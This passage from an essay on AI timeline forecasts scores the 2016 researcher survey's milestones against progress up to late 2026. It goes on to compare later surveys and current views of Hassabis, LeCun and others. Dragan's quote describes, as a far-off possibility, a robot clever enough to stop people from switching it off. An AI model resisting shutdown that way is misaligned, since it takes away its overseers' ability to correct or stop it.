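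Averages of this kind conceal a great deal of disagreement. Respondents from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, while those from North America gave it 74. The researchers also asked about particular tasks and jobs, with these results:

| Task or job | Year when machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people |
|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 |
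| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Working in retail | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |

The forecast depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which they called the full automation of labour. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138, which is 77 years later than the date for HLMI.

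The two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the discrepancy is far too large to result from who happened to be asked which question.

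One likely reason is that the questions brought different things to mind. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered several particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and it is easy to think of a job that seems impossible to automate. "Every task" is more abstract, and may suggest a single machine that can do anything. Whatever the reason, few respondents can have had a settled view about the date, since a settled view would not move by three-quarters of a century with the wording. A survey with a careful definition and a known population can measure how a field answers a particular question, but it can't establish what will happen.

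The low response rate also matters because people with strong opinions about human-level AI may have been more likely to reply. The respondents were also fairly new to research, with a median career of about six years. 67% said machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers, while 10% said the first. For a typical respondent, the second half was roughly 2013 to 2016, when deep learning was spreading through the field. They had good reason to feel that progress was speeding up, but little experience of the periods when it had slowed down.

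### What the conference could agree on

Given this range of opinion, it makes sense that Principle 19, which the organisers called "Capability Caution", refers to a lack of consensus. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2029 and someone who expected it in 2200 could both sign it, so the vote in its favour is not evidence of participants' timelines.

The caution also advises only against assuming that AI will stop short of some level, not against assuming that it will get there quickly. Dan Weld, the computer scientist who had praised LeCun's talk, agreed with the principle but was still bothered by it. He complained in *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists misusing the technology. Roman Yampolskiy, who directed a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of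 Louisville, defended the one-sidedness. He argued that cryptographers plan for the worst case by default, and that if people prepare for extremely capable AI that never arrives, they will still be in good shape. His argument supports preparation, but it doesn't make an early date more likely, and it leaves out the resources that preparation might take.

Banavar gave Conn a different reason for avoiding assumed limits: they might hold back useful technology. He described intelligence as the ability to process information from every possible source and use it to predict the future and adapt to it, and said it was "entirely in the realm of possibility" that machines could do that. Neither he nor Dragan, in her January interview with Conn, gave a date, but Dragan said that a robot clever enough to stop people from telling it to switch off "sounds far off and abstract".

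## How the forecasts compare with progress to 2026

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers is the easiest forecast to score. Besides HLMI, it covered 32 narrower milestones, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a definition and a median date for each. The respondents together gave AI a 50% chance of passing a milestone by its median date. If they judged the odds well, AI should pass about half of the milestones by their median dates. The table scores fifteen of the milestones.

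| Milestone | Median date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players on new levels | 2019 | No clear demonstration |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Passed in 2019, when the program Pluribus beat leading professionals |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Close: in 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players, but not the very best |
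| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | 2022 | Missed its date: robots shown in 2024 and 2025 folded clothes more slowly |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Passed in about 2022 (OpenAI's Whisper) |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Passed in about 2023 (large language models) |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Passed in 2021 (OpenAI's Codex) |
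| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No clear demonstration |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Passed in 2020 on the standard set of 57 games (DeepMind's Agent57) |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 2025 | Passed for short clips in about 2022 (Microsoft's NaturalSpeech) |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Passed by 2023 (GPT-4) |
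| Beat the best Go players with no more practice games than they have had | 2034 | Open |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | Passed in 2025 |
| Routinely produce research for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Nearly passed in 2026 |

Some of these verdicts depend on the milestones' exact conditions. The Python milestone assumes that the system sees only a specification and a few worked examples, but Codex was trained on many copies of such algorithms. The Go milestone is hard only because it limits the number of practice games. Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo about 100 million, and no published program has reached his level with as few games as he played.

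The respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of being reached within ten years, so AI should have reached at least ten of those by mid-2026. On a fairly generous count, it reached exactly ten: seven in the table and three more about answering factual questions, two of which involve finding the answers online. That is a respectable result, but language models account for most of it, so it is closer to one correct forecast than to ten independent ones.

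Researchers were too optimistic about robots and far too pessimistic about mathematics, two large errors that offset each other in the total. They expected a machine to fold laundry 28 years before one could match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. In November 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student had scored 90.

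### Mathematics and physical work

The milestone for mathematics research requires a system to prove publishable theorems routinely and on its own, and to think of the theorems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The proofs satisfy most of the definition, but people drew up the list of problems, so this work doesn't show that the model can choose worthwhile theorems itself.

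More recent forecasts were no more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. If the solution holds, it came less than two years after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

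Progress has been fast on broader tests too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced very hard questions from many disciplines, and the best model at the time scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the newer model could use tools and the exam's makers had deliberately chosen questions that the models of the day got wrong.

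AI has also begun to do AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In 2023, researchers expected it to take 19 years before AI could research and write a good machine learning paper.

People are still better than AI at some intellectual work, though not always by much. In forecasting, for example, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck, compared with 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still individually beat every program. The experiments on continual learning found that models also remain poor at building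 up skill over a long series of related tasks.

The gap is much wider in physical work. No robot can wire a new house or run an operating theatre, and as LeCun said in Seoul, none can do a new task without training. Companies began running driverless trucks on a few American motorways in 2025, but the survey's 2027 forecast for truck drivers refers to the whole job. Researchers also badly misjudged the order in which AI would learn tasks. In the 2023 version of the survey, they predicted that AI would take 17 years to be able to install the wiring in a new home and 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem.

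### How expert opinion changed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of that 2023 survey. The 2,778 researchers who answered had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved thirteen years earlier in the single year between the last two surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that time.

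Forecasts for particular tasks barely changed over the same year. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks, and the forecast dates for these moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. The forecast for human-level AI as a whole changed far more. Respondents may have become more optimistic about tasks that weren't in the surveys, but it seems likely that the new date partly reflected general excitement about AI.

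The wording of the question still mattered a great deal. The combined answer was 17 years away when people named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. As in 2016, a separate group was asked about the automation of every occupation and gave a date of 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers collected in April and May 2026 from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and from "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields who were attending a summit also gave dates.

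| Who answered | When | What AI has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,714 of the researchers in the 2023 survey | Autumn 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | Outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
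| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Be able to do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, better and more cheaply | 2033 |

The panel's dates need adjusting because the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming this happened before 2100. The median expert gave only an 80% chance that it would, so an overall probability of 50% corresponds to a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional probabilities were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between the two gives an overall median of about 2057.

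The safety leaders' target includes physical jobs, which ought to make it harder to reach than the institute's, but their date is 17 years earlier than the experts'. The choice of respondents therefore matters more than the definition. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on its dangers, and the organisers of a summit on those dangers are more likely to invite them. The safety leaders' answers reflect the views of their own community rather than the whole field.

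### Who has been right lately

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

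Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he hedged between the faster trend and a return to the slower one. Second, he misread the scale. Early in a benchmark's life, steady progress tends to multiply the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects the next step to add another two points will guess much too low.

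His conclusion is probably right, but the timing of the exercise favours it. Early scoring will find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast. A forecast of 2030 is clearly wrong once the event happens in 2026, but if the event won't happen until 2040, nobody can count the forecast as wrong before 2030. The same applies to the 2016 milestones with dates still to come.

Forecasts whose dates have passed have a more mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of the most prominent predictions, had settled five by September. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was correct. The failures included Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Prominent predictions tend to be extreme,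 so these results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

*AI 2027*, a detailed and aggressive scenario from April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, compared its numerical predictions with the results and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to 75% in July. At that rate, a step the scenario puts a year away takes 16 months. A scenario that many readers had thought wild was therefore closer to what happened than most of the expert forecasts Todd scored. But forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now were right, as Todd acknowledges.

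### The panellists now

Hassabis is now the most optimistic of the eight with a current forecast on record. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces his statements through the year. In April he thought there was a very good chance of AGI within five years. In June, at Stanford, he said three to five years, give or take a year. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

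The report attributes the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug discovery company, whose software is more than twice as accurate as its predecessor at predicting how drugs bind to proteins in the hardest cases. This is impressive but is limited evidence about general intelligence, since the software does one kind of job. Hassabis also has an incentive to be optimistic because he runs a company that sells AI, but he had the same incentive in 2018, when he told Ford that DeepMind was a long way from its next milestones.

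Demis Hassabis doesn't think today's models are nearly good enough. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he expects AGI, unlike them, to reason consistently and have original ideas. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* mentions his "Einstein Test" for AGI, which is to train a system only on what physicists knew before Einstein's work and see whether it discovers relativity.

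LeCun's views have changed much less. He accepts that language models are useful for writing code and finding information, but argues that they are not a path to human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of their actions or cope with the messiness of the real world. On a podcast in March 2024, he said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. Since a decade was his minimum, this is compatible with the 50 to 100 years he gave Ford.

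One of his arguments is mathematical. If each word fragment that a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, the probability that an answer of n fragments is still correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each fragment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 37% chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 fragments has less than one chance in 20,000. Long pieces of work should therefore almost always contain an error.

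The formula is correct, but the assumption that models can't recover has turned out to be wrong. Reasoning models notice and fix many of their own mistakes, and they can run their code to test it. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this figure had passed three hours by May 2026. The median expert on the institute's panel had expected it to reach only 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

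In an excerpt from his book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright points out that nobody gives a language model a dictionary, but it develops its own subtle way of representing what words mean by learning to predict the next word. This is a good answer to the claim that models only shuffle words. It doesn't answer LeCun's point about action, because a model could represent the meaning of "slippery" perfectly and still lack the skill to carry a wet glass. LeCun's case is much weaker for office work than it was in 2018, but still fairly strong for work in kitchens and on building sites.

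Bengio changed his mind more than LeCun. In 2018 he thought guessing a date was useless. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he estimated that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away and began to speak mainly about its dangers. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI.

Dragan now leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In January 2017 she said that a robot resisting being switched off seemed far off and abstract. In April 2025 she and her colleagues wrote that they were highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030.

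Etzioni told Ford that his institute's programs earned about a D on full school science exams. In September 2019, a year after Ford finished his interviews, the institute's program Aristo correctly answered more than 90% of the questions on an eighth-grade test, though this counted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Schmidhuber's "soon" can't be judged wrong yet, because his hardware figures pointed to about 2042.

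### Whether human-level AI already exists

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and had described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had built AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

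Brockman has a reasonable case if AGI is defined loosely, for example as doing many kinds of intellectual work about as well as a competent person. Hassabis says that AGI by his definition is two or three years away. HLMI as AI Impacts defines it clearly doesn't exist, because machines would have to do every physical task too.

The stricter definitions all contain a word like "every", which makes them depend on whatever AI does worst. If Tᵢ is the year when machines first outdo people at task i, then HLMI arrives in the year

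T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

An early success at one task doesn't change the date when AI can do every task, unless that task would have come last. Success in mathematics could still matter indirectly, if AI that is good at research speeds up work on robots. Otherwise, the researchers' forecast of 2061 could be right even if their forecast for mathematics is off by about three decades, provided that building a robot that can wire a house takes until then.
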